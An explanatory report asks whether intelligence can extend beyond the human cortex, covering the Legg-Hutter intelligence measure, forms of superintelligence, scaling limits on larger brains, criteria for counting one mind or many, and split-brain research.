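# Can intelligence be extended beyond the human cortex? Larger brains, many minds and machines

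## What it would mean to exceed the human cortex

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, and human language, planning and reasoning largely depend on it. Most of it is neocortex, the part that grew most strikingly in human evolution. *Length of the Neurogenic Period*, a paper on how this tissue develops, reports that the human neocortex is 2.6 millimetres thick on average and would cover 1,600 to 2,000 square centimetres if spread flat, about the area of a square 40 to 45 centimetres on a side. Pittella's *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) puts about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, in the cortex. Both figures are uncertain, as study averages for the cortex range from 10.2 to 21 billion, and Goriely's *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) gives a range of 61 to 99 billion for the whole brain. A count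 in a single chimpanzee found about 7.4 billion cortical neurons.

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next, and it writes by picking one token after another.

An agent is any system that perceives, decides and acts in a loop. People and animals are agents in this sense. In current AI, the word usually means a language model that works through a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code.

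### Three claims about limits

People who say the cortex marks a limit on thinking may be making one of three different claims. The biological claim is that brains made of neurons cannot get much better than the human one. The universal claim is much stronger. It says that no system can far exceed a human, whatever its substrate, meaning the physical material and machinery on which the thinking runs. The third claim, closure, is that some things are beyond the understanding of minds like ours, however long we work at them. The philosopher Colin McGinn holds this about free will and the relation of mind to body, among other problems.

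The universal claim implies the biological one, but not the reverse, because neurons might be close to their limit while other materials are nowhere near theirs. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the subject's vocabulary, thinks that people could improve on the present brain but that machines would still surpass the improved version. He wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, that the limits of machine substrate "far exceed those of a biological cortex however far enhanced".

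Closure is compatible with either answer. If some other kind of mind could grasp what McGinn thinks humans cannot, closure would count against the universal claim, because that mind would exceed ours in a way no effort could make up for. If no possible mind could grasp it, the limit is not specific to the human cortex. A similar worry about machines is the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones.

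Most of the dispute about machines concerns the universal claim. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the usual case against it. He argues that the human brain is constrained by its number of cells, its energy supply, the speed of its signals and the size of the skull. Other systems need not share these constraints, so human abilities are, in his words, "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". He adds that ability varies a good deal among people and across species, and that machines already match or beat people at calculation, games and image recognition. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet making a similar point, that we need not assume in advance that the efficiency of human thought is a ceiling.

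This seems right, and it shows that the human level has no special status. But it shows little about how much room lies above that level, because removing a constraint helps only where the constraint was limiting performance. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give a good example of where it might not be. When 40 percent of the people in a survey decline to state their income, a larger survey with the same response rate does not fill the gap. Only a different kind of data, or an assumption about the people who didn't answer, can fill it. The two economists see no sign that current machine learning will beat humans at such problems. A system could still be far ahead of people on other problems, so this falls well short of the universal claim, but it is a reason to specify the tasks whenever a system is said to be far ahead.

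### A score for any agent

Comparing a person with a machine requires a measure of intelligence that does not assume a human body or a human education. The best-known formal measure comes from *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007). The paper condenses a long list of psychologists' definitions into one, defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This report uses the word in that sense. The definition concerns only results, so it leaves open whether the agent is conscious and how it works inside.

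To make this precise, they let the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up each time two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

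The agent's score adds up its performance over all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that turns the history so far into the next action (or into probabilities for each action).
- $\mu$ is one environment. It includes the rule for handing out rewards, so it amounts to a task.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments, those whose behaviour a computer program could specify, with the restriction that total reward never exceeds 1.
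- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the Legg-Hutter score.

The tasks need unequal weights, because giving infinitely many tasks the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Favouring simple tasks is a choice, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An intelligence test marks 58 as wrong, and the formula likewise gives higher scores to agents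 that expect simple patterns.

Suppose only three tasks exist, and two agents attempt them: a generalist and a chess specialist. The numbers are invented, and the bit counts are far smaller than real games would need.

| Task | $K$ (bits) | Weight | Generalist's $V$ | Specialist's $V$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing biased coins | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A small maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
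| Chess | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The generalist scores 0.450 + 0.050 + 0.003 = 0.503. The specialist plays perfect chess but scores only 0.100 + 0.050 + 0.031 = 0.181. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

If the generalist became perfect at chess, its score would rise only from 0.503 to 0.531. This weighting makes differences on complicated tasks count for almost nothing, so two agents with similar scores could differ greatly in their ability to do, say, research mathematics.

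The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives each a probability of $2^{-K}$. It then raises the probability of the environments that fit its observations and lowers the rest. To choose an action, it considers the possible futures in all the remaining environments and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run this procedure, since no program can work out $K$ in general, and even if $K$ were known, the planning would take far too much computation. AIXI can still lose to a specialist on the specialist's own task, because it is optimal only on the weighted average across environments.

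Legg and Hutter did not know where humans fall on this scale. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and wondered whether people score all that high compared with some learning algorithms. The formula does not refer to humans or place them near AIXI, so there is mathematical room above the human level, though a physical machine may not be able to reach much of it.

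The main objection is that an average over all computable tasks may not reflect the tasks that matter. Legg and Hutter themselves acknowledge this problem in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report they wrote with Genewein, Franklin and colleagues. Dominitz and Manski object to the weights because they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They point out that simple and complex things exist side by side throughout nature and society. The choice of weights matters because, with equal weights in the toy case, the specialist would win by 0.533 to 0.467.

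One could restrict the average to tasks of present and future human interest. Genewein and colleagues consider this, but reply that a hard restriction would bring in strong assumptions and invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Their reply is a better defence of the mathematics than of the measure's relevance. Anyone who wants to know whether a system could outdo people at medicine or engineering has to choose the tasks on grounds other than program length. The score is still useful for the more modest point that intelligence comes in degrees and that human performance is one position on the scale, which would be the top only if the tasks rewarded being human.

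### Better than whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an artificial system about as capable as a typical single human across most cognitive tasks, which is how Genewein and colleagues use the term. Usage varies, however. *Human ≠ AGI* argues that humans are not fully general, so a fully general system would already be superintelligent.

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, 2024). In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also defined superintelligence as exceeding the best individual human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He left the substrate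 open, so it could be a computer, a network of computers, or cortical tissue in a culture dish.

Bostrom later distinguished three forms that superintelligence could take, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions. Speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". The usual analogy for quality is the gap between humans and other animals, since a chimpanzee would not learn algebra even if it had more time.

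The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. A collective needs work that can be divided into parts, and it must spend effort on communication between them. According to the guide, a fast single mind can therefore do at least as well as a comparable collective, though groups bring more diverse knowledge and approaches. In Bostrom's terms, the forms differ in direct reach, which is what each can do by itself, but share the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the others. Quality is harder to measure than speed or the number of members, because it is not at all clear what a tenfold increase in quality would mean.

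Google DeepMind's 2026 standard for superintelligence is much stricter than Good's or Bostrom's. Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. It must do this across virtually all domains of human activity. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because without some cutoff humans could in principle match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer.

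Whether a system counts as superhuman can depend on whether it is compared with one person or with an organisation. According to Bostrom, a new computer chip took about 400 engineers in the late 1990s, so the chip company was superhuman at chip design compared with any one of them. He nevertheless refused to call companies or the scientific community superintelligent, because they are not intellects and they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, he noted that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A machine exactly as good as the best living chip engineer would outperform nearly every individual at chip design but do much worse than the company. Genewein and colleagues list, among the AI achievements of 2026, the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is far beyond a lone programmer,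 but perhaps not beyond a large, well-run team.

The universal claim is ambiguous in the same way. If "a human" means one person without help, ordinary organisations already disprove it for a wide range of tasks. If it means the best that people can do together, even a machine with Einstein's abilities would not disprove it. Carlsmith counts corporations and nations as human because people are their central parts and human abilities still constrain them. Counting them this way seems the fairer test of machines, but it would hide most of what people gain by working together, so both comparisons are needed.

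Intelligence could exceed that of a single human cortex in four ways. The first is a larger brain with more neurons of the same kind, which bears most directly on the biological claim. The second is to connect a brain to machines or to other brains, which leaves the cortex in place but changes what it can draw on. The third is for many minds, whether people or AI agents, to work as one system, which is Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence. The fourth is to build machines from other materials, which avoids the skull's limit on size and the slow signals of neurons, but not physical limits such as the speed of light. These routes can be combined. Because software can be copied exactly, a single superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues use the term, might consist of millions of instances of one program working in parallel.

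## How far a brain made of neurons could grow

The simplest way to extend intelligence beyond the human cortex would be to grow a larger cortex. A neuron receives signals at contact points called synapses and sends signals along a thin fibre, the axon, which ends in synapses on other neurons. Cell bodies and short-range wiring make up the grey matter. Long axons linking distant regions form the white matter beneath it, which gets its colour from myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. A bigger brain has room for more neurons, and primate species with more cortical neurons tend to be more capable. But each added neuron needs connections to the rest, and the wiring grows faster than the number of neurons.

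### Why the wiring outgrows the neurons

If every unit in a network had its own line to every other, 100 units would need 9,900 lines and 200 units would need 39,800. Doubling the units roughly quadruples the number of lines, so no large brain is wired this way. As brains get larger, each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that each module of the human cortex, a cluster of neurons that work together, connects directly to about a thousand others, which is enough for a signal to get from any module to any other in about two steps.

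White matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get larger. Across monkeys, apes and humans, Hofman found that grey matter grows as brain volume to the power 0.985 and white matter as brain volume to the power 1.241. Doubling the brain's volume multiplies grey matter by 1.98 and white matter by 2.36. White matter takes up 9 percent of the brain of a pygmy marmoset, one of the smallest monkeys, and about 35 percent of a human brain. Hofman projects that white matter would take up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, a little over twice the human volume.

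Larger brains also have more specialised areas, with dense wiring inside each area and few long links between areas. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi, quoted in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, thinks this specialisation mostly compensates for the connection problem. Biologists long regarded it as a mark of intelligence, but Changizi says it "doesn't tell us that the brain is smarter".

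### Distance, speed and thickness

Conduction delay is the time a signal takes to travel from one part of a thinking system to another. The human brain is about 15 centimetres across. *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, gives signal speeds of about 1 metre per second in axons without myelin and about 10 in the small myelinated axons of the white matter. At those speeds, a signal takes 150 milliseconds to cross the brain through unmyelinated axons and 15 through myelinated ones. Each synapse adds about 2 milliseconds. In a brain twice as wide, the crossing times would be 300 and 30 milliseconds, not counting synapses.

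Thicker axons carry signals faster, so a larger brain could in principle use them to avoid longer delays. If the brain doubles in width, every long axon becomes twice as long, and its signals must travel twice as fast to keep the delay the same. According to Cochrane and colleagues, an axon without myelin must be four times as thick to carry signals twice as fast. A myelinated axon must be twice as thick, which gives it four times the volume per unit of length.

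| If width doubles and delay stays the same | Myelinated axon | Axon without myelin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thickness | × 2 | × 4 |
| Cross-section | × 4 | × 16 |
| Volume of one axon | × 8 | × 32 |
| Volume of all axons, if their number rises eightfold | × 64 | × 256 |
| Volume of the whole brain | × 8 | × 8 |

In the better case, each long axon takes up eight times as much space, and the brain is also eight times as large. The larger brain can therefore keep its old delay only if it has no more long axons than before, however many neurons it has gained. If the long axons increased in proportion to the neurons, the white matter, which now fills a third of the brain, would need more than twice the volume of the entire enlarged brain.

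Most axons stay thin, and therefore slow, at every brain size, but larger brains add a small number of thick, fast ones. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, a study of the fibres that join the two halves of the mouse brain, reports that most axons are around 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres across in all species. It concludes that the few thick axons do not make up for the longer distance between the halves, which may be why the halves came to specialise. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* likewise describes a large population of similar axons in every species and only a few that widen much with brain size.

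Faster signals require more energy as well as more space. The human brain is 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its energy at rest, and communication accounts for 80 percent of the energy used in the cortex. According to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 percent faster. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* points out that thick, heavily myelinated axons use resources even when they carry no signals.

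Smaller neurons would keep the brain compact, but there is also a limit to how thin their axons can be. An axon produces electrical pulses using ion channels, tiny protein valves in its membrane that sometimes open at random because of heat. A wide axon has so many channels that one opening by accident makes no difference. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that at a diameter of 150 to 200 nanometres, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Better wiring would not remove this limit, because it follows from the physics of ion channels.

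### Whether larger brains are in fact slower

For these reasons, thinking should slow down as brains grow. Itoh, Konoike and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebral cortical processing time is elongated in human brain evolution*, tested this prediction with sounds. They placed electrodes on the scalps of awake humans, rhesus monkeys, marmosets and one chimpanzee, and timed a wave of cortical activity that follows the start of a sound. The wave peaked after about 40 milliseconds in marmosets, 50 in rhesus monkeys, 60 in the chimpanzee and 100 in humans. Signals take nearly the same time to travel from the ear to the cortex in all these animals, so the difference must arise within the cortex.

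The delay followed the number of cortical neurons almost perfectly and the radius of the brain less closely, so distance was not the main cause. An earlier wave, at about 50 milliseconds in humans, followed the radius more closely than the number of neurons. Itoh and colleagues suggest that the later response is slower in larger brains because it involves more neurons, each of which needs time to add up its inputs before it fires. A straight line through the four species adds a little under 4 milliseconds for each extra billion neurons, which would put a brain with twice the human number at about 165 milliseconds. This extrapolation is weak because it rests on only four species, one of them represented by a single animal. Some of the delay may be useful, since a longer window lets the cortex analyse sounds that change over time, such as speech.

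There is also evidence that large brains compensate rather well for their size. Large groups of neurons fire in regular rhythms, which help distant regions exchange signals at the right moments. *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing* (Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer, 2013) reports that most of these rhythms have nearly the same frequency in all mammals, although brain volume varies 17,000-fold. The slow waves of sleep cross the human cortex at 1.2 to 7 metres per second, but the rat cortex at only 0.02 to 0.1. Buzsáki and colleagues attribute this mainly to the thicker long-range axons of large brains. The main exception to the stable frequencies is a rhythm of the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, which runs at 6 to 10 cycles a second in rodents and only 1 to 4 in humans. They suggest that the hippocampus works as a single densely connected unit and so cannot limit its wiring as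 the rest of the cortex does.

These findings are compatible, because thick axons can keep distant regions synchronized even as the work within each region takes longer. But thick axons take up space, which is a large part of why white matter grows so fast as brains get larger. A brain can keep its delays short only as long as it has room for these axons.

### Hofman's ceiling

Hofman first proposed a limit to the growth of white matter in *Brain evolution in hominids* (2001) and set it out again in his 2014 review. He took the curves that relate cortical volume to brain volume in living primates and extended them to sizes that no primate has reached. He then subtracted the cortex, with its white matter, from the whole brain to find the room left for everything else, including the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and the brain stem, which keeps the heart and lungs going.

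At first this remainder grows with the brain. But because white matter grows faster than the brain as a whole, the cortex takes up a rising share of each additional cubic centimetre. At a brain volume of 3,575 cubic centimetres, the cortex takes up all of the added volume, and the remainder peaks at 366 cubic centimetres. Beyond that point, the other structures shrink as the cortex grows, until at about 8,750 cubic centimetres the brain would consist entirely of cortex. Hofman concludes that processing power peaks at around 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the modern human volume, because larger brains would become worse at integrating the work of their neurons. He puts humans at about two thirds of the maximum and writes that we have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence".

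That last step is the weakest. The two-thirds figure for humans refers to the modelled volume of the non-cortical parts of the brain, and the model does not measure how well a brain thinks. Hofman treats this volume as a guide to processing power because, he argues, a growing cortex with shrinking support would integrate information less well. He may be right, but on the same curves a brain of 6,000 cubic centimetres would still have about as much non-cortical tissue as ours and several times as much cortex. That alone seems no reason for it to be less capable than a human brain. Longer delays might make it less capable, but the model does not include them.

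The position of the peak is also uncertain. Hofman gives the exponent for white matter as 1.241, with a margin of 0.02 either way. If the curve is held fixed at 100 cubic centimetres, the size of a monkey's brain, changing the exponent by that margin moves the peak to roughly 2,600 or 5,400 cubic centimetres. A separate argument points to the same region. Folding lets a large cortical sheet fit into a skull, but all the axons of a fold must pass through the opening at its base. Hofman cites a calculation by Prothero and Sundsten that the total area of these openings is greatest in a brain of about 2,800 cubic centimetres and shrinks beyond that as the folds get narrower. The geometry therefore suggests a peak somewhere between two and four times the human volume, if primate brains kept to their present plan.

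### Cochrane's estimate

Cochrane and colleagues define an intelligent system as one that compares its present situation with memories of past ones, and they count it as more intelligent the more memories it can compare per second. A signal should therefore reach every synapse as quickly as possible. It takes time to cross synapses and to travel along axons, and changing the number of connections shortens one of these times and lengthens the other.

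If a brain has $M$ synapses and each element connects directly to $I$ others, a signal needs about

$$P = \frac{\log M}{\log I}$$

steps to reach them all. With more connections there are fewer steps, but the extra axons enlarge the brain, so each trip takes longer. Cochrane and colleagues worked out three cases with $M = 10^{15}$, 2 milliseconds per synapse and a signal speed of 10 metres per second. The sizes are very rough.

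| Direct connections per element | Steps | Width of brain | Time at synapses | Time in transit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms | 101 ms |
| 10,000 (human) | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| All the others | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms | about 10,000 ms |

Signals are delayed mainly at synapses in a sparsely connected brain and mainly along axons in a fully connected one. The two delays are nearly equal in the human brain, so on this view our number of connections suits the speed of our axons and synapses and is not a requirement of intelligence in general.

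They also calculated that making the axons four times as bulky would double the speed of their signals but make the brain 1.6 times as wide, so signals would cross it only about 25 percent faster. The extra blood vessels that a bigger brain needs would cut the gain to about 15 percent.

Their paper gives two figures for how much the human brain's performance could still improve. When they varied connectivity and signal speed together, the human brain was 20 to 30 percent below the best possible performance, which a brain of about twice our volume would reach. In their conclusions, however, they write that the human brain is within 10 to 20 percent of its "absolute maximum". They do not explain the difference. Hofman quotes 20 to 30 percent, the figure their analysis supports. Neither figure should be given much weight, because the optimum is so broad and flat and the inputs are approximate.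 For instance, they assume the brain is 10 centimetres wide and produces 50 watts of heat, whereas Hofman gives 15 watts.

A larger problem is that the estimate measures something close to reaction time, which in Bostrom's terms is speed and not quality. Cochrane and colleagues say that their definition ignores whether a system uses clever methods to choose its response. A difference of 10 milliseconds matters much less to someone working on a proof for a month than to an animal dodging a predator. A brain that took twice as long over each step but could keep twice as many ideas in mind might well be the better mathematician, but this model would rank it lower.

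Both models therefore support a narrow form of the biological claim, that enlarging the primate brain on its present plan brings smaller and smaller gains and probably stops being worthwhile at a few times the size of ours. Laughlin, as Scientific American reports, also expects diminishing returns and doubts that there is a hard limit comparable to the speed of light.

### What changes when the design changes

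Hofman states that his projection assumes a constant design, and that new structures or more specialised areas might evolve. That assumption matters because mammals already differ in how their brains scale. In rodents, neurons get larger as the brain grows, so they pack less densely. In primates, most neurons hardly change in size. According to Scientific American, Jon Kaas of Vanderbilt University and his colleagues concluded that a rodent with 100 billion neurons, roughly the human number, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for the human brain. The wiring also scales differently. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that white matter in rodents grows as about the square of the number of cortical neurons, so twice the neurons need about four times the white matter, partly because the axons get thicker.

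A biologist who knew only rodents and made a projection like Hofman's would conclude that the wiring becomes impractical far below the human number of neurons. That limit would be correct for rodents but not for every brain made of neurons. Hofman's model may likewise miss how far a brain could grow if its neurons were arranged in a way not found in any primate.

A larger brain does not necessarily have more cortical neurons. An African elephant's brain is about three times as large as ours, which puts it above Hofman's peak for primates, but Itoh and colleagues note that it has fewer cortical neurons. Elephant neurons are larger and much less densely packed, so signals between them have further to travel.

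Birds offer a better test, because their brains are built differently. Neurons in the mammalian neocortex are arranged in six layers and in columns, while those in the corresponding part of a bird's brain form clusters. Bird neurons are also small and tightly packed, probably because flying animals need to be light. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) compared two pairs of species with similar neuron counts. The blue and yellow macaw has 3.1 billion neurons and the squirrel monkey 3.2 billion, while the grey parrot has 1.6 billion and the owl monkey 1.5 billion. Eighty-three people read descriptions of how each animal behaves in the wild, with most clues to its identity removed. On the whole, they judged the two species with more neurons to be more intelligent, largely because of their tool use, and rated neither birds nor primates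 above the other.

Opinions about written descriptions are weak evidence, and AI Impacts could not check them against tests of the animals. But *Biology, geometry and information* (Jost, 2021) also describes bird brains as much smaller than mammalian ones yet capable of comparable intelligence. So the layered cortex is not the only workable design, and neurons can be packed more closely than they are in primates, which shortens the connections between them. Nobody knows how the bird design would perform with 16 billion cortical neurons, because no bird has close to that many.

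Gerhard Roth of the University of Bremen gives a reason to doubt that much better designs exist. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look nothing alike, but Roth says their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events share the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, there may be little left to improve. This argument is reasonable for small circuits but less persuasive for whole brains, because the lineages did not converge on the same overall design and evolution can only modify what an animal already has.

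### Differences between people

The models also don't easily explain why some people learn advanced mathematics as children while others never manage it. Healthy adults rarely differ in brain volume by as much as a factor of two, and brain size is only weakly related to scores on intelligence tests. Cochrane and colleagues calculate that the human brain is only 20 to 30 percent below an optimum that would require twice its volume. If so, a 10 percent difference in volume between two people should have a barely noticeable effect on intelligence.

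Something other than size must account for most of this, and the layout of connections is one candidate. Scientific American describes a 2009 study in which Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how many intermediate areas a signal passes through between regions. People with shorter paths tended to have higher IQs. In the same year, Edward Bullmore and his collaborators found that, among 29 healthy people, those with the most direct and fastest communication had the best working memory, the ability to hold several items in mind at once. Both findings are correlations, and the second comes from a small group, but they suggest that a few long-distance connections make a considerable difference between brains of the same size.

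It is hard to say how much room this leaves above the best human performance. The gap between people may look larger than it is, because intelligence tests leave out what nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a face or following a conversation. Much of the variation may come from many small genetic faults, each of which makes a brain work slightly worse. In that case the most able people would have the fewest faults, and they might already be close to the best that the design allows. Alternatively, combining the helpful genetic variants might produce a brain well beyond that of anyone who has lived. We cannot tell from brain volume which of these is right.

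### Limits that are not limits on thinking

The size at which human brains stopped growing is weak evidence of the size at which thinking would stop improving, because larger brains had other disadvantages. The anthropologist Schoenemann notes that brain volume roughly tripled over some three million years despite serious drawbacks: brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, larger brains take longer to mature, and a pelvis suited to walking makes it harder to give birth to a large-headed baby. *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution* (Martin and Isler, 2010) treats energy supply as a key issue for large-brained primates in particular. A newborn's brain uses 65 percent of the body's resting energy, and for most of human history a bad season could leave too little food to supply it.

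A reliable food supply and surgical birth relax some of these limits. Hofman thinks birth was not a firm barrier, since much of the brain's growth can happen afterwards. He also thinks the heart and blood vessels could have evolved to supply and cool a much larger brain. Cochrane and colleagues found that if cooling were the only limit, a brain could be at least ten times as wide as ours. Blood vessels would set a tighter limit, because their share of the brain's volume doubles each time its width doubles. They take up about a fourteenth of the human brain and would fill about half of a brain eight times as wide, but delay and wiring become a problem at far smaller sizes.

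Cortical tissue grown outside a body, as in Bostrom's example of a culture dish, would not be limited by the size of the mother's pelvis or by how much one person can eat. It would still have slow axons and noisy ion channels, and its white matter would still grow faster than its grey matter as the tissue got larger. Cochrane and colleagues argue that a tenfold improvement would require improving axons, synapses, electrical pulses and cooling all at once, and they doubt that genetic engineering could do this.

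## What counts as one mind and what counts as many

If a single cortex cannot usefully grow much larger, several could still work together, and machines could join them. To compare such a system with one human cortex, we need a way to tell whether it is one mind or several. This is difficult because a single brain also consists of parts. A multi-minded system is one whose parts could each count as a mind on their own, as committee members do and single neurons do not.

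Four criteria seem reasonable for treating a system as one mind:

- Shared memory: what one part learns soon becomes available to the others.
- Fast internal communication: signals pass between the parts quickly, compared with the time each part needs for a step of its own work.
- One stream of decisions: the system settles on one course of action at a time, and its parts carry it out.
- One set of goals: the parts work towards the same ends.

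These criteria don't settle whether a system is conscious, or whether it has a mind at all. They only help to count.

A split-brain patient is a person in whom surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 250 million axons that joins the two halves of the cortex. A mixture-of-experts model is a language model with many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The table's entries are rough judgments, and some are open to argument.

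| System | Shared memory | Fast communication | One stream of decisions | One set of goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal brain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Split-brain patient | In part | Little between the halves | Disputed | Apparently |
| Octopus | Unclear | Limited between arms and brain | Unclear | Yes |
| Ant colony | In scent trails and the nest | No | For a few choices, such as a nest site | Largely |
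| Company | In its records | No | For official decisions | In part |
| A thousand copies of one language model | Only what they learned in training | No, unless someone links them | No | Yes, if their instructions agree |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mixture-of-experts model is one mind by every criterion, despite its name. Each expert does only part of the arithmetic for the next token, so the experts do not form separate opinions and compare them. The thousand copies can count as many minds, even though they know the same things and would react to a given situation in much the same way, because nothing that one copy reads today reaches the others without a channel between them.

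The criteria conflict most over the ant colony and the company. Ants share their goals more fully than employees do, because most worker ants do not breed and can pass on their genes only through the colony. But a colony has no equivalent of a company's board, which can commit the whole company to a contract even though its employees want different things and may hear of the contract a week later.

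How much a delay matters also depends on what the parts are. A one-second delay hardly matters between two people, but it is long for two language models that could each write a hundred tokens in that time.

There is too little evidence to say whether an octopus has one mind or many. Most of its neurons are in its arms, which can manage some movements without the brain. *How to Live in the Moment*, a paper on the evolution of consciousness, mentions a proposal that some animals have naturally split brains, but adds that researchers still dispute whether even human split-brain patients have a divided consciousness.

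### When surgeons divide a brain

Surgeons cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy that drugs cannot control. Each half of the cortex mainly controls the opposite hand, and the right half receives whatever appears to the left of where a person is looking. Speech usually depends on the left half. An experimenter can therefore show something to the right half alone and test whether the patient can talk about it.

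Split-brain patients usually cannot combine what the two halves of the brain see. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers on different sides of the debate, describes a patient known as Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and had no idea why. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says "dog" and draws a fire with the left hand but never reports a hot dog, because each half of the brain has handled only its own word.

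Many researchers concluded that the operation leaves two minds in one head. *An information integration theory of consciousness* gives a theoretical reason for this. It uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how strongly a system integrates information, and identifies a conscious mind with a part of the system where Φ reaches a peak. In a simplified model of the brain, cutting the connections between the halves replaces one large peak with two smaller ones. A third, much weaker peak still covers both halves, because they receive shared input from deeper parts of the brain.

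Other evidence points to a single mind. Most patients say they feel unchanged after surgery, and they behave normally in company. De Haan and colleagues report that patients can tell whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. They also see a dot jump from one side to the other. All patients tested so far can detect a flash anywhere in view and report where it was, with either hand or aloud.

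The present dispute began when Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients at length. Neither could compare pictures shown on opposite sides of the visual field, which is the standard finding. But both recognised objects on either side far better than chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. This held even when they were confident of their answers, which the researchers took as a sign of conscious sight. They concluded that the operation splits perception but leaves one conscious perceiver. *Visual integration across fixation* reports something similar in a patient who could still combine the two sides deliberately but no longer did so automatically, and who was unaware of the failure.

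There are three main explanations for the remaining unity, and more than one may be true. Information may cross through deeper connections that the surgeons left intact. Each half of the brain may have some control over the arm on its own side. Or one half may pick up cues from the other, such as a slight movement of the eyes or face. This is known as cross-cueing, and it would allow two minds to appear to be one.

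Bekir and colleagues tested three patients with a completely cut corpus callosum and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one task they touched a finger and asked the patient to indicate the matching place, either on the same hand or on the other. One of the fully split patients was right 26 times out of 26 on the same hand but only 4 out of 30 across hands, where guessing would give seven or eight. BT was right 10 times out of 10 both ways, and he did about as well on every other task. The researchers had expected him to fail every non-visual task. They see no sign of unified control in the fully split patients and suggest that cross-cueing explains Pinto's results.

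Some of their comparisons are too small to be strong evidence. One fully split patient named three of five objects placed in the left hand. They class this as chance performance, but it narrowly missed their threshold for success (p = 0.058). Recovery time might also explain part of the difference, since BT had almost six years to recover before they first tested him, while the others had between six months and just under three years.

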